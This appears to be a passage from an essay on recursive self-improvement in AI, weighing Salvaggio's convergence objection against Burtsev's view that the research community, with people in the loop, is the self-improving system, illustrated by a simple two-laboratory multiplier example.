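Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is when people still choose many of the goals and signals. If agents with the same training work only from one another's output, Salvaggio expects them to converge on the same ideas, like a microphone that picks up its own speaker until the sound turns to noise. A working loop would need more varied input, which Salvaggio considers difficult but not impossible.

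This is a good objection to the claim that a language model can improve itself without outside help. It is weaker against the claim that a loop containing language models can produce general intelligence, because such a loop can include people, experiments and other AI systems.

Burtsev treats the whole research system, including people, laboratories, chips and evaluation procedures, as the system that improves itself, and shows that where we draw its boundary can change whether improvement is self-sustaining. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 times as much at the same laboratory, and 0.4 times as much at the other through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, since 0.7 is less than 1. Together they can, at least until research gets harder, because each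 improvement leads to 1.1 times as much in total, so in this case the "self" that improves is the research community.

Keeping people in the loop also means that self-improvement needn't stop at the language models' own limits. People already have general intelligence, so they can supply the judgement that the models lack, while the models write the code and run the experiments. But people work slowly, and a company in a race may be tempted to leave them out. Whether language models can choose the right successor by themselves matters most if people are left out.
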